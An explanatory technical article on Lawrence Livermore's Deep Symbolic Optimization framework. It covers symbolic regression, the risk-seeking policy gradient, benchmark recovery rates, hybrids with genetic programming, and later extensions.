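# Deep Symbolic Optimization: Lawrence Livermore's search for short equations and readable control policies

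## Finding equations from data, and the Livermore project

Deep Symbolic Optimization (DSO) is an open-source framework from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a US government laboratory in California. It trains a neural network to write short mathematical expressions, scores each expression on a task, and uses the scores to train the network further. The expressions can be equations that describe a dataset or rules for controlling a system. DSO grew out of deep symbolic regression (DSR), a method only for finding equations, which six Livermore researchers first posted in December 2019.

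Symbolic regression is the search for a short formula that fits a dataset when nobody knows its form in advance. Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, give the example of a table that lists pairs of masses, the distance between them and the gravitational force that pulls them together. From this table and a list of permitted ingredients (multiplication, division, the variables, some constants), a symbolic regression program should ideally find F = G·m₁m₂/r², or an algebraically equivalent formula.

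In ordinary regression, the analyst chooses the form of the equation before fitting it to the data. To fit a straight line, the analyst chooses y = a + bx, and the computer finds a and b. Fitting a neural network works the same way on a much larger scale. The designer fixes the architecture, and training adjusts the numbers inside it. Such a network can match the data very closely, and that may be enough for predictions within the range of the data.

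A scientist usually wants more than accurate predictions. A physicist can see from the gravity formula that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, check that the units work out, and ask what happens at distances nobody has measured. The physicist can't do this by reading the weights of an equally accurate neural network. Petersen, in *Hypothesis Testing via Artificial Intelligence*, the laboratory's report on the project, calls deep learning "an engineering success" and "a scientific failure", because it solves complex tasks without producing new knowledge. That is a harsh judgment of a whole field, but it explains why a group of machine-learning researchers went looking for formulas.

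### Fitting the data and finding the true formula

A formula can fit the data closely and still be wrong. For example, if the data come from y = sin x with x between 0 and 0.5, the cubic x − x³/6 stays within 0.0003 of the sine, so with even slight measurement noise the two would be hard to distinguish by fit. Outside that range they can differ widely. At x = 3, the sine is about 0.14 and the cubic is −1.5.

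Researchers therefore test their methods on problems whose answer they already know. In *Deep Symbolic Regression*, Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019) count a formula as recovered only if a computer algebra system confirms that it is equivalent to the true one, so x·x is accepted for x². The recovery rate is the share of independent runs that recover the formula. The team ran each test problem 100 times with different random seeds, so DSR's 72% on sin(x²)cos(x) − 1 means that 72 runs found that function. The rate also depends on how many formulas each run may try. In *Deep Symbolic Optimization*, the team's own overview of the framework, Hayes, Leno Da Silva and colleagues (2025) include a limit of 2 million candidate formulas per run in the definition.

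The team loosened its rule for success on noisy data, because a formula can score better than the true one by fitting the noise. A run counts as a success if the true formula is anywhere among the best trade-offs between score and complexity that the run found.

Recovery rate is a strict and narrow measure. A formula that is wrong by one small term scores zero, the same as one that is completely wrong. Researchers also can't compute a recovery rate for real data with no known law behind it, which is the situation the method is meant for. In that situation, they can judge a formula only by its fit and simplicity.

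### Why the search is hard

A formula can be written as a string of tokens, each an operator, a variable or a constant from a fixed list called the library. With nine tokens in the library (the four arithmetic operations, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and a single variable x), there are 20 valid expressions of three tokens, about 8.6 million of ten, and about 2 × 10²⁴ of thirty, the maximum length that Petersen and colleagues allow. Many of these are the same function written differently, and sensible restrictions remove more. But the count grows by a factor that approaches eight with every added token, so a run of 2 million candidates covers almost none of the longer expressions. If the library also includes adjustable constants, their values must be fitted numerically for each candidate that contains them.

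When the Livermore team first wrote about DSR, researchers believed that symbolic regression was NP-hard, but no one had proved it. Virgolin and Pissis published a short proof in 2022. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large family of notoriously difficult problems, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

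Virgolin and Pissis start from the unbounded subset sum problem, which is known to be hard. The problem is to decide whether you can reach a target by adding up given whole numbers, using each as often as you like. With 6, 9 and 20 you can reach 44 (four sixes and a twenty) but not 43. This example becomes a dataset with one data point, where the variables are x₁ = 6, x₂ = 9 and x₃ = 20 and the value to predict is the target. If the library contains only addition, every possible formula is a sum of copies of the variables, and one with zero error exists exactly when the problem has a solution. So anyone who could always find the best formula quickly could also solve the subset sum problem quickly. Real symbolic regression allows arbitrary constants, which would make this dataset trivial to fit, so Virgolin and Pissis add a second data point in which everything is zero. This forces any added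 constant to be zero as well.

*Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) objects that expressions this simple cannot represent something like sin(x² + 2x³), and offers another proof that covers more complex ones. The objection questions the earlier proof's relevance but does not refute it, because a general problem is hard if any special case of it is hard. The number of variables the earlier proof requires seems a more important limitation. Hayes and colleagues write that symbolic regression is NP-hard "even for low-dimensional data", but the subset-sum construction needs one variable for each number in the puzzle, so it does not establish hardness for datasets with only two or three variables.

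NP-hardness also concerns worst cases, so it does not rule out finding any particular law of nature. It does explain the state of the field as Virgolin and Pissis describe it. Some algorithms guarantee the best formula, but only within a small, restricted set. The others, including DSO, search widely with no guarantee.

### Genetic programming

For decades, the standard way to search widely has been genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza pioneered. It starts with a population of random formulas, each stored as an expression tree with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends. It then makes new formulas by swapping branches between trees (crossover) and replacing branches at random (mutation). It measures how well each tree fits the data, keeps the better ones with higher probability, and repeats. Eureqa, the commercial program that Petersen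 and colleagues call the gold standard of symbolic regression, came out of this tradition.

The Livermore team wrote that genetic programming, the older method, scales poorly to larger problems and that its results depend heavily on settings such as how often to mutate. They presented both claims as common knowledge, not as their own findings. In their comparison, they tried 800 combinations of settings for genetic programming and 81 for each method that used a neural network. The extra tuning made the comparison fairer, but it did not measure how much genetic programming's results depend on its settings.

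Genetic programming performs well despite these complaints. Virgolin and Pissis point to SRBench, a public benchmark that had by then compared more than 20 algorithms on more than 250 datasets. The most accurate was Operon, a genetic programming method, and another such method, GP-GOMEA, was best at finding simple formulas with decent accuracy. The Livermore researchers later built genetic programming into their system.

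### A large model that searches for small ones

Petersen and colleagues use a neural network to find small, readable formulas, although the network itself is large and opaque. They call the idea simple: "use a large model to search the space of small models". The network generates candidate formulas and the user keeps the best one, so nobody has to interpret the network.

Earlier attempts had tied the neural network and the formula more closely together. Sahoo and colleagues (2018) built networks whose internal units were symbolic operators, so that the trained network amounted to a formula. This allowed ordinary training, but only after simplifications that ruled out functions as basic as √x and sin(x/y). GrammarVAE, a 2017 system that searched a compressed numerical space of formulas, had trouble recovering exact expressions and sometimes produced invalid ones. DSR is closer to neural architecture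 search, a method from outside symbolic regression in which one network generates designs for other networks and learns from how well they perform. DSR borrows this arrangement to produce output that a person can read.

DSR uses a recurrent network, which works through a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a summary of the steps so far. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in the library, and the program draws one token according to those probabilities. This repeats until the formula is complete.

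Such a network can't be trained in the usual way, which is to compare its output with a correct answer and trace the error back through the network to adjust its weights. No correct answer is available, and a formula's score can't be traced back to the weights in the same way because the network builds each formula through a series of random draws.

Reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, gets around both problems. The rule for choosing what to do next is called the policy, which in DSR is the network's set of probabilities. A policy gradient method uses sampled attempts to improve the policy. Suppose the reference level for scores is 0.6 and the formula x·sin(x) scores 0.9. The update makes each choice that led to this formula slightly more likely: multiplication as the first token, then x, then sine, then x again. A score of 0.3 would have made the same choices less likely.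 Over many batches, the network becomes more likely to produce formulas that fit. The standard method raises the average score, whereas DSR uses a risk-seeking policy gradient, which trains the network only on the best-scoring fraction of each batch.

Petersen and colleagues also liked this problem for methodological reasons. Scoring a formula takes little compute, so they could repeat every experiment often enough for statistical tests, and there were established benchmarks and competing methods to compare against. In neural architecture search, by contrast, it is still difficult even to measure how efficient a search is.

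### The people, the money and the uses

The six researchers were Brenden Petersen, Mikel Landajuela Larma (who publishes as Mikel Landajuela), T. Nathan Mundhenk, Claudio Santiago, Soo Kim and Joanne Kim. The first version of their paper dates from December 2019. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, later accepted it as an oral presentation for its virtual meeting in May 2021. LLNL announced the acceptance and the public code in *Novel Deep Learning Framework Includes New Repo*.

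The team soon extended the method beyond equations. Its training loop can work with any object that can be written as a sequence of tokens and scored, so the team rebuilt the code for more general use and named it DSO. According to the README of *Deep Symbolic Optimization*, the package supports two tasks, "regression" for equations and "control" for formulas that act as control policies, and users can define others. In 2022, the team introduced a unified framework that combined DSR with four other search strategies. LLNL reported that it beat 12 other teams on the real-world track of a symbolic regression competition that year.

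The official software record, LLNL's *Deep Symbolic Regression*, lists the sponsor as the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. It lists the licence as BSD 3-clause, which lets anyone reuse and modify the code. The research money came through the laboratory's internal programme, Laboratory Directed Research and Development. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge grants 19-DR-003 and 21-SI-001, with additional support from Livermore's Data Science Institute and Computational Engineering Directorate.

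In the executive summary for grant 19-DR-003, Petersen said the project could speed up designing, building and testing across the agency's work, including stockpile stewardship (the upkeep of the nuclear arsenal), advanced manufacturing and weather prediction. The main example in his later project report is antibody design. Antibodies are proteins, so a program can treat their chains of amino acids as sequences of tokens. Livermore's GUIDE programme (Generative Unconstrained Intelligent Drug Engineering) used DSO to search among mutant versions of antibodies for ones with better properties, such as tighter binding to a particular pathogen. The report gives no measured result for this use.

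Researchers in GUIDE, a partnership with the US Defense Department, redesigned a COVID-19 antibody to work against omicron variants and published the work in *Nature*. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a platform that combined experimental data, structural biology, bioinformatics and molecular simulation with a machine learning algorithm. The description does not show how much DSO contributed, so it would be a mistake to count the antibody as evidence for DSO.

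The other engineering use that Hayes and colleagues mention is power converters, the circuits that change electricity from one voltage or form to another. A 2022 workshop paper in the README's list uses DSO to choose component sizes for a converter whose circuit layout is already fixed. As in the antibody work, the search produces a design rather than an equation.

### The code and the team since 2022

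Public development of the code has almost stopped. In November 2025, the *Releases* page of dso-org, the project's account on the code-hosting site GitHub, listed four releases, each tied to a conference paper. The newest was for the 2022 unified framework. As of January 2026, according to the tracking site SourcePulse, the code had last changed about a year earlier, and nobody had opened an issue or proposed a change in the past month. The README lists no maintainer. This doesn't prevent anyone from running the software, but new users probably can't count on help.

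Research continued after the releases stopped. Pettit, Lee and colleagues presented an extension, *DisCo-DSO*, at a 2025 conference. Its network chooses numerical constants along with the tokens, instead of leaving them to a separate optimizer as DSR does. The README's list of ten supported papers does not include *DisCo-DSO*.

Landajuela was still at Livermore in June 2026, according to the laboratory's staff page. On a personal site, Landajuela describes leading a team there and working on protein design for medical countermeasures and on interpretable AI. The latest sources on Petersen, the DisCo-DSO paper and the 2025 overview, both list Livermore as Petersen's affiliation, but they don't show where Petersen works in late 2026.

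## How the network writes a formula and learns from its score

Petersen and colleagues use sin(cx)/log(y) to show how DSR writes a formula. In this example, x and y are input variables, and c is a constant whose value the program works out later.

The expression tree has division at the top. Its left branch holds sine, followed by multiplication, which takes c and x as its arguments. Its right branch holds the logarithm, which takes y. Reading from the top down, and finishing each left branch before starting the right one, gives the sequence ÷, sin, ×, c, x, log, y. The sequence needs no brackets because every operator takes a fixed number of arguments.

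### Choosing the tokens

The program starts with one open position, the top of the tree. Each token fills one position and opens as many new ones as it has arguments: two for division, one for sine, none for a variable or constant. The formula is complete when no open positions remain.

| Step | Parent | Sibling | Token drawn | Open positions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | ÷ | 2 |
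| 2 | ÷ | none | sin | 2 |
| 3 | sin | none | × | 3 |
| 4 | × | none | c | 2 |
| 5 | × | c | x | 1 |
| 6 | ÷ | sin | log | 1 |
| 7 | log | none | y | 0 |

At each step, the network receives the parent and sibling of the position it is about to fill. It receives these instead of the previous token because neighbours in the sequence can be far apart in the tree. For example, the logarithm comes right after x in the sequence but is four branches away in the tree.

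From these inputs, the network can't tell at step 6 whether the previous token was x or y, because the x drawn at step 5 never appears as a parent or sibling. Butterworth, Grigorian and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Deep Variational Inference Symbolic Regression*, point out that the network may not see every earlier token, and their version also gives it the previous token.

The probability of the whole formula is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the network gave each of the seven tokens a probability of 0.3, it would write this formula about once in 4,600 attempts.

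### Ruling out unwanted formulas

The program applies constraints in situ, meaning while the network is still writing. Before each draw, it sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Petersen and colleagues used four rules:

- A formula has between 4 and 30 tokens.
- The arguments of an operator can't all be constants, since the result would just be another constant.
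- A function can't directly undo the one above it, as in log(exp(x)).
- Sine and cosine can't appear anywhere inside another sine or cosine.

In the worked example, the last rule excludes sine and cosine at steps 3 to 5. The program also excludes a second constant at step 5 and the exponential at step 7. If the network starts with ÷ and x, a second variable would end the formula at three tokens, which is below the minimum length, so the program forbids it.

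The team defended the rule against nested trigonometric functions by saying that they appear in virtually no scientific domain. That claim is too strong, since a frequency-modulated radio signal has the form cos(at + b·sin(ct)), which the rule prevented DSR from writing.

Genetic programming can apply such rules only after a mutation or crossover, by rejecting results that break them. When the team tried this, genetic programming's average recovery rate fell from 60.1% to 32.3%, so for the main comparison they kept only its limits on length and number of constants.

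### Fitting constants and scoring

A finished formula may still contain placeholders for constants, such as c. The program starts each constant at 1 and uses BFGS to look for the values that give the highest score. BFGS is a standard algorithm that climbs towards a peak using the slope and an estimate of the curvature. Hayes and colleagues say this fitting typically takes more computation than any other step in such systems. To limit it, Petersen and colleagues allowed at most three constants per formula and halved the number of candidates in experiments that used constants.

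BFGS finds a nearby peak in the score, which may not be the highest. This can happen with sin(cx), because the fit repeatedly improves and worsens as c changes. If the true value of c were 10, a search starting at 1 could stop at a wrong value and give the correct formula a poor score. DSR recovered all five test formulas with constants in every run, but the team had checked in advance that this problem did not occur on its benchmarks.

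The score depends on the normalised root-mean-square error (NRMSE). This is the typical size of the formula's errors divided by the standard deviation of the values to predict. The reward is

R = 1/(1 + NRMSE).

A perfect fit scores 1. A formula that always predicts the average has an NRMSE of 1 and scores 0.5. If a formula produces an invalid result on the data, such as the logarithm of a negative number, it scores 0. The reward does not favour simplicity, so only the length limit keeps formulas short.

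### Training for the best result instead of the average

Let θ be the network's weights, τ a formula, and p(τ|θ) the probability that the network writes it. The standard objective is the expected reward:

J_std(θ) = E[R(τ)].

This is the sum of p(τ|θ)·R(τ) over all formulas. Training needs its gradient ∇, the direction in which to change θ so that the objective rises fastest. A formula's reward does not depend on θ, so only its probability changes. Because ∇p = p·∇log p, the gradient is

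∇J_std(θ) = E[R(τ)·∇log p(τ|θ)].

The right-hand side is an average over formulas that the network writes, so researchers can estimate it from a batch of samples without differentiating the reward. To reduce noise in the estimate, they usually subtract a baseline from each reward, such as a moving average of earlier rewards. This introduces no bias, because ∇log p averages to zero over all the formulas the network might write.

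The average score is a sensible goal for a controller that must work every time, but in symbolic regression the user keeps only the best formula out of perhaps 2 million. A network whose formulas all score 0.7 has a better average than one whose formulas mostly score 0.1 and occasionally 1, but the second is more useful. Petersen and colleagues call this mismatch between training for the average and keeping only the best the "expectation problem".

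Their alternative averages only over the best fraction ε of formulas. If R_ε(θ) is the reward that marks the start of this top group, the risk-seeking objective is

J_risk(θ; ε) = E[R(τ) | R(τ) ≥ R_ε(θ)].

Changing θ has two effects on this average. It shifts probability among the formulas in the top group, and it moves the threshold. The group must always contain a fraction ε of the total probability, which fixes how the threshold moves. Substituting this into the derivative gives

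∇J_risk(θ; ε) = E[(R(τ) − R_ε(θ))·∇log p(τ|θ) | R(τ) ≥ R_ε(θ)].

The threshold now serves as the baseline, which the mathematics determines rather than the user. The program estimates the threshold from a batch of N formulas, adds up the terms for formulas at or above it, and divides the sum by εN.

The objective is the average over the best fraction ε of outcomes, the reverse of conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages over the worst fraction ε. Maximising CVaR produces a cautious policy that avoids very bad outcomes. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor derived the gradient of CVaR in 2014, and the Livermore team adapted their proof by replacing the bottom of the distribution with the top.

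Suppose ten formulas score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and ε is 0.2. The threshold is 0.5. The formula that scores 0.5 has a weight of zero, so only the top two affect the update, with weights of 0.1 and 0.4. If the baseline were the batch average of 0.39 instead, all ten would affect it. The best would have a weight of 0.51, and the five lowest would have weights between −0.09 and −0.29. The best formula would supply 30% of the total absolute weight, compared with 80% under the risk-seeking rule. Under that rule, the seven lowest scores could all fall to zero without changing the update, so the network isn't penalized for trying formulas that fail.

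In the experiments, each batch had 1,000 formulas and ε was 0.05, so about 50 formulas affected each update. The program also added a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the network spreads its probability over the tokens. This makes the network less likely to settle on one choice too soon. A run of 2 million formulas made 2,000 updates, and the program returned the best formula found at any point in the run.

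The rule had the intended effect when the team trained on √x. By the end, the risk-seeking version had a higher average reward among its top formulas than the standard gradient, and its best formula was better, though its average across the whole batch was lower.

Priority queue training, a method from 2018, also concentrates on the best formulas. It keeps a list of the highest-scoring formulas found so far and trains the network to make them more likely, giving each equal weight. The Livermore experiments used a list of ten. The method works less well when scores are random, because one lucky score can keep a poor formula on the list. When the team added random noise to the scores on one problem, DSR's recovery rate stayed stable, while the success of priority queue training came to depend heavily on luck.

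### The Nguyen experiment

The main test used the Nguyen suite, a set of 12 formulas common in symbolic regression research. Each problem had 20 data points and was run 100 times. DSR, priority queue training, genetic programming and the standard gradient could each try 2 million formulas per run, while Eureqa ran to completion. The table gives the recovery rates Petersen and colleagues reported.

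| Formula | DSR | Priority queue | Eureqa | Genetic programming | Standard gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. x³ + x² + x | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 2. x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | 100% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 47% |
| 3. x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | 100% | 86% | 95% | 100% | 4% |
| 4. x⁶ + x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | 100% | 93% | 70% | 100% | 1% |
| 5. sin(x²)cos(x) − 1 | 72% | 73% | 73% | 45% | 5% |
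| 6. sin(x) + sin(x + x²) | 100% | 98% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| 7. log(x + 1) + log(x² + 1) | 35% | 41% | 85% | 0% | 3% |
| 8. √x | 96% | 21% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 9. sin(x) + sin(y²) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10. 2sin(x)cos(y) | 100% | 91% | 64% | 76% | 99% |
| 11. x^y | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| 12. x⁴ − x³ + ½y² − y | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | **83.6%** | **75.2%** | **73.9%** | **60.1%** | **46.7%** |

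The gap between DSR and the version trained with the standard gradient is the best evidence for the new training rule, because both used the same kind of network, constraints and constant fitting, and the team tuned each separately.

DSR's lead over priority queue training and Eureqa is less secure, because it comes mostly from one problem, √x. The library had no square root, so a method had to build one, for instance as exp((x/(x + x))·log(x)). Without this problem, the averages would be 82.5% for DSR, 80.6% for Eureqa and 80.1% for priority queue training. The rates are precise because each problem was run 100 times, but repeated runs don't show whether the 12 problems are representative.

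DSR had an average recovery rate of 59.0% on four harder variants, compared with 40.5% for priority queue training, 14.8% for genetic programming and 0.5% for Eureqa. Changing the −1 in problem 5 to −2 cut Eureqa's recovery rate from 73% to 1%, while DSR's rose from 72% to 87%. These results make DSR's success with √x look less like a fluke, though the team that built DSR also devised the variants.

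The team tuned the settings on problems 7 and 10, then included both in the final averages. DSR leads even without them, averaging 86.8% on the other ten problems, compared with 77.0% for priority queue training and 73.8% for Eureqa. On problem 7, DSR did much worse than Eureqa, even though the team had tuned on it.

No method recovered problem 12, but some came closer than DSR. DSR's average NRMSE was 0.202, compared with 0.139 for genetic programming and 0.068 for Eureqa, whose formulas often had around 100 tokens. DSR writes every formula from scratch. Petersen and colleagues suggest that genetic programming can instead reduce the error by making small corrections to an existing formula, even if its form is wrong.

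The team also added noise to the data, up to 10% of the typical size of the values, and repeated the test with ten times as many data points. DSR had the highest recovery rate for both dataset sizes. The team then ran ablation tests, removing the risk-seeking rule, the entropy bonus and the constraints to see what each contributed. Removing any one of them did not make performance collapse, but removing certain combinations seriously reduced it.

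DSR took 32 minutes on one processor core to try all 2 million formulas, while genetic programming took 23 minutes. When runs could stop at the correct formula, DSR averaged 8 minutes and genetic programming 15.

### Early commitment and overlong formulas

Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Exploration in Policy Gradient Search*, found that the network often settled on one choice of first token early in training. If it settles on addition, it stops exploring formulas that start with division, such as sin(cx)/log(y). The entropy bonus was supposed to prevent this, but it gave equal weight to the entropy at every position, so the network could get the bonus by varying only the later tokens.

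The hierarchical entropy bonus multiplies the entropy at position i by γ^(i−1), where γ is less than 1. With γ = 0.85, the tenth token's entropy counts 23% as much as the first's, so the bonus rewards uncertainty more in early choices than in later ones.

The same researchers found that untrained networks favour long formulas. At the start, every token is equally likely. The basic Nguyen library has four operators that take two arguments, four that take one, and a single variable, so each draw adds a third of an unfilled position on average. Formulas therefore tend to grow until they reach the length limit. Even if the program makes the three types of token equally likely, the expected length without a limit is infinite.

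The remedy is a soft length prior, which adjusts the probabilities without forbidding anything. Before a target position, it makes variables and constants less likely so that formulas don't end too soon. After that position, it makes operators with two arguments less likely. The team set the target at position 10, and at position 5 the prior cut the relative weight of variables and constants to about 8% of its previous value.

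With both changes, average recovery on the Nguyen problems rose from 83.8% to 88.4%, and the average length of the best formula fell from 19.9 tokens to 14.1. The search also needed an average of 429 updates instead of 593. Part of the gain may come from tuning, since the team tried up to 25 combinations of settings for the new version and five for the old one. The later hybrid with genetic programming scored higher.

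### When the best formulas tie

Another weakness of the risk-seeking rule appears when every formula in the top group has the same reward. That reward is also the threshold, so all the weights are zero. The network learns nothing from its best formulas, and only the entropy bonus changes it. Bastiani, Kirby and colleagues (2024) call this a tail barrier in *Complexity-Aware Deep Symbolic Regression with Robust Risk-Seeking Policy Gradients*, which they published at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, in May 2026.

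They prove that converting errors of unlimited size into a bounded reward can always create such ties, because a computer stores numbers with limited precision. The proof does not show how often this happens in practice. Ties may more often occur because a network close to settling on one formula fills the top group with copies of it.

Their solution weights formulas by rank instead of by reward difference. In the batch of ten above, the best formula would get a weight of 1, the second-best 0.5 and the rest zero, up to a common scaling factor. If the top three tied, each would get a weight of 1. The update no longer vanishes, but it doesn't depend on how far ahead the best formula is. If the tied formulas are copies of one formula, the update makes that formula even more likely, which could worsen early commitment.

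Bastiani and colleagues also replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and added a complexity penalty to the reward. Their system outperformed DSR in recovery and accuracy on SRBench. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the ranking rule, but they report that each component helped in separate ablation tests.

### Other ways to reward a formula

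In *Beyond Error-Based Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) question scoring formulas by fitting error. Formulas with very different structures can have similar errors, so a rising score may lead the search away from the true formula. Their system gives a reward of 1 if a formula is accurate enough at every data point and 0 otherwise. Rewards of 1 are rare, so the system also learns from failed formulas by treating the values they produced as if they had been the target.

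For formulas of 15 or 16 tokens, this method recovered 88% on average, while DSR recovered 29%. Neither recovered any of the five formulas longer than 30 tokens. The new reward gives no partial credit, but different formulas can still fit the same data. The cubic that approximates a sine over a short range would still get full reward unless the required accuracy were very strict.

When data are few or noisy, several formulas may be plausible. A Bayesian method gives each formula a probability based on the data and on prior assumptions, and these probabilities form a distribution called the posterior. Butterworth and colleagues train a network much like DSR's to reproduce the posterior instead of searching for a single best formula. Their reward is the log-likelihood of the data under the formula, plus the log of the formula's prior probability, minus the log of the network's probability of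 writing it. The average of this reward is highest when the network's probabilities match the posterior, so they dropped the risk-seeking rule, which doesn't maximise that average.

In one test, the data came from y = x² and the constraints allowed only four formulas. Because the method assumed noisy data, x² had a posterior probability of only 36%, while sin(x) and x each had 31%. The network matched these probabilities almost exactly. Its estimates became less accurate as the researchers raised the maximum formula length, and they stopped at 12 tokens because they could no longer compute the correct probabilities for comparison.

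DSR's entropy bonus is related to this approach. Hayes and colleagues prove that maximising average reward plus entropy brings the network as close as possible to choosing each formula with probability proportional to e^R, where R is the formula's reward. But DSR gives entropy a weight of only 0.005. If the average-reward version used that weight, its target distribution would make a formula about 500 million times as likely as one whose reward was 0.1 lower. The bonus slows the network's convergence on a single formula, but it is far too weak to preserve a realistic range of alternatives.

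*Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (Boussif, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2026) gives entropy its full weight and uses the logarithm of the posterior, up to a constant, as the reward. Its system, ERRLESS, writes variables and constants before the operators that combine them, so it can check physical units while building a formula and rule out, for example, adding a time to a speed. It also draws the values of constants from the network, so it doesn't have to fit them separately for each candidate. On the noisiest synthetic data, averaging its predictions over many formulas gave a better fit than PySIPS, an earlier Bayesian method.

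## Combining search methods, and the benchmark results

Genetic programming can fix a single wrong term in a formula, whereas DSR writes every formula from scratch. But genetic programming doesn't use what it finds in one run to choose better starting formulas for the next. *Symbolic Regression via Neural-Guided Genetic Programming Population Seeding* (Mundhenk, Landajuela and colleagues, 2021) combined the two methods.

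### The hybrid with genetic programming

Each round of the hybrid has four steps:

1. The network writes a batch of formulas, as in DSR.
2. These formulas become the starting population for genetic programming, which would normally start from random ones.
3. The population evolves by mutation and crossover for a fixed number of generations. The program chooses the survivors of each generation by tournament, repeatedly drawing a few formulas at random and keeping the best of them.
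4. The program picks the best formulas from all the generations, adds them to the network's own batch, and trains the network on both.

Genetic programming then restarts from a new batch. With the example settings in the project's README, it runs for 20 generations per round and returns the 50 best formulas. Mundhenk's team got the best results with 10 to 25 generations.

Training on evolved formulas causes a theoretical problem. The policy gradient is an average over formulas the network generates, but the evolved formulas come from genetic programming. The usual correction requires the probability that genetic programming would produce each formula. Nobody can calculate that probability, so the team used the gradient uncorrected. Priority queue training avoids the problem because it makes the formulas on its list more likely, wherever they came from.

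With priority queue training, the hybrid averaged 91.4% recovery on the Nguyen problems, compared with 83.6% for DSR. Two thirds of that gain came from problem 7, which the team had used for tuning and where recovery rose from 35% to 97%. On the other 11 problems, the hybrid averaged 90.9% and DSR averaged 88.0%. The hybrid still never recovered problem 12, although its best formula had a much smaller error than DSR's.

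### What the network contributes

Since the hybrid had nearly solved the Nguyen suite, the team wrote the Livermore set, 22 new problems of widely varying difficulty. It tested several versions of the system on 37 problems: the Livermore set, the Nguyen suite, and three ratios of polynomials known as the R problems. Each version ran 25 times on each problem. The team tuned the settings on one Nguyen problem and one R problem, but no Livermore problems. The table gives recovery rates from Mundhenk and colleagues.

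| Version | All 37 | Nguyen | R | Livermore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, priority queue training | 74.9% | 92.3% | 33.3% | 71.1% |
| Hybrid, standard gradient | 74.3% | 93.7% | 28.0% | 70.0% |
| Hybrid, risk-seeking gradient | 74.0% | 92.7% | 39.3% | 69.8% |
| Hybrid, network trained only on its own formulas | 66.3% | 89.0% | 24.0% | 59.6% |
| Hybrid, network never trained | 66.0% | 90.7% | 17.3% | 59.1% |
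| Genetic programming alone, with restarts | 63.6% | 88.7% | 2.7% | 58.2% |
| DSR alone | 45.2% | 83.6% | 0.0% | 30.4% |

In DSR alone, the risk-seeking gradient had far outperformed the standard one. In the hybrid, the choice of training rule makes no detectable difference overall. The three recovery rates lie within one percentage point of each other, and the margin of error is 1.5 points. This is probably because genetic programming now selects excellent formulas for the network to learn from, even when the training rule optimizes average performance. The entropy bonus no longer matters much either, since the recovery rate without it was 74.0%.

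When the network trained only on formulas it had generated itself, the hybrid did about as well as when the network wasn't trained at all. The gain of roughly nine points came from training the network to imitate the evolved formulas.

Genetic programming alone also outperformed DSR, even on the Nguyen problems, where genetic programming had averaged 60.1% in the original experiment. The new version restarted regularly, combined four kinds of mutation, and used DSR's constraints. DSR's original lead therefore seems to have depended on comparison with a weaker version of genetic programming.

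The team also adapted GEGL, a 2020 hybrid for designing molecules, to the same problems. GEGL allows only one generation of evolution per round, and it recovered 64.1%.

### Learning from Wikipedia's formulas

Scientists' formulas share patterns that a new network hasn't learned. Three members of the Livermore team tried to teach it some of these patterns. They extracted 798,998 mathematical expressions from 41,763 Wikipedia pages and trained a separate recurrent network to predict the next token in these expressions, much as a language model predicts the next word.

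During the search, the program multiplies DSR's probability for each token by the Wikipedia network's probability raised to the power λ, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the Wikipedia network gives x four times the probability of exp at some position, λ = 0.5 doubles the odds of x over exp. With λ = 0, the Wikipedia network has no effect.

Hayes and colleagues report that average recovery on the Nguyen problems rose from 83.8% to 85.0%, and the average search took 537 steps instead of 593. Recovery of problem 5, sin(x²)cos(x) − 1, rose from 76% to 94%, but recovery of problem 7 fell from 35% to 27%. The team tried ten values of λ, so choosing a favourable one could account for part of the small average gain.

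### Five methods in one system

In their 2022 paper *A Unified Framework for Deep Symbolic Regression*, Landajuela, Lee and colleagues created uDSR by adding three more methods to the hybrid of DSR and genetic programming.

**Problem simplification.** AI Feynman, a system from outside Livermore, uses neural networks to look for structure in a dataset. If a function of x and y is a function of x multiplied by a function of y, the program can search for each factor separately. It keeps splitting until each piece has one variable. The original AI Feynman then solved the pieces by brute force and polynomial fitting, whereas uDSR applies its other methods to them. uDSR also searches for a solution to the undivided problem, so a misleading split wastes time but doesn't prevent that search.

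**Pre-training on synthetic data.** DSR starts from scratch on every dataset and learns about the data only through its formulas' scores. In uDSR, a second network condenses the data points into a list of numbers, which sets the starting state of the network that generates formulas. The team trained both networks in advance on artificial problems, using formulas drawn at random under DSR's priors. It tried supervised training, which makes the known formula more likely, and reinforcement learning, which rewards any formula that fits the data. On a new dataset, only the network that generates formulas continues to learn.

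**The search itself.** DSR and genetic programming work together as in the 2021 hybrid, with the risk-seeking gradient as the training rule.

**The linear token.** This token stands for a weighted sum of simple terms, here powers and products of the variables up to degree three. Suppose the true formula is

y = sin(x₁) + exp(1.2x₁³ + 3.4x₁x₂).

The network only has to write sin(x₁) + exp(linear), which takes five tokens. The program then rearranges the equation:

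linear = log(y − sin(x₁)).

DSO calculates the right-hand side at every data point and finds the weights by least squares, dropping terms whose weights are close to zero. With exact data, it gets weights of 1.2 and 3.4. Unlike BFGS, this method can't settle on a solution that is only locally best, and it is much faster. According to the README, adding ordinary adjustable constants lengthens a run from minutes to hours, while the linear token adds only a little time.

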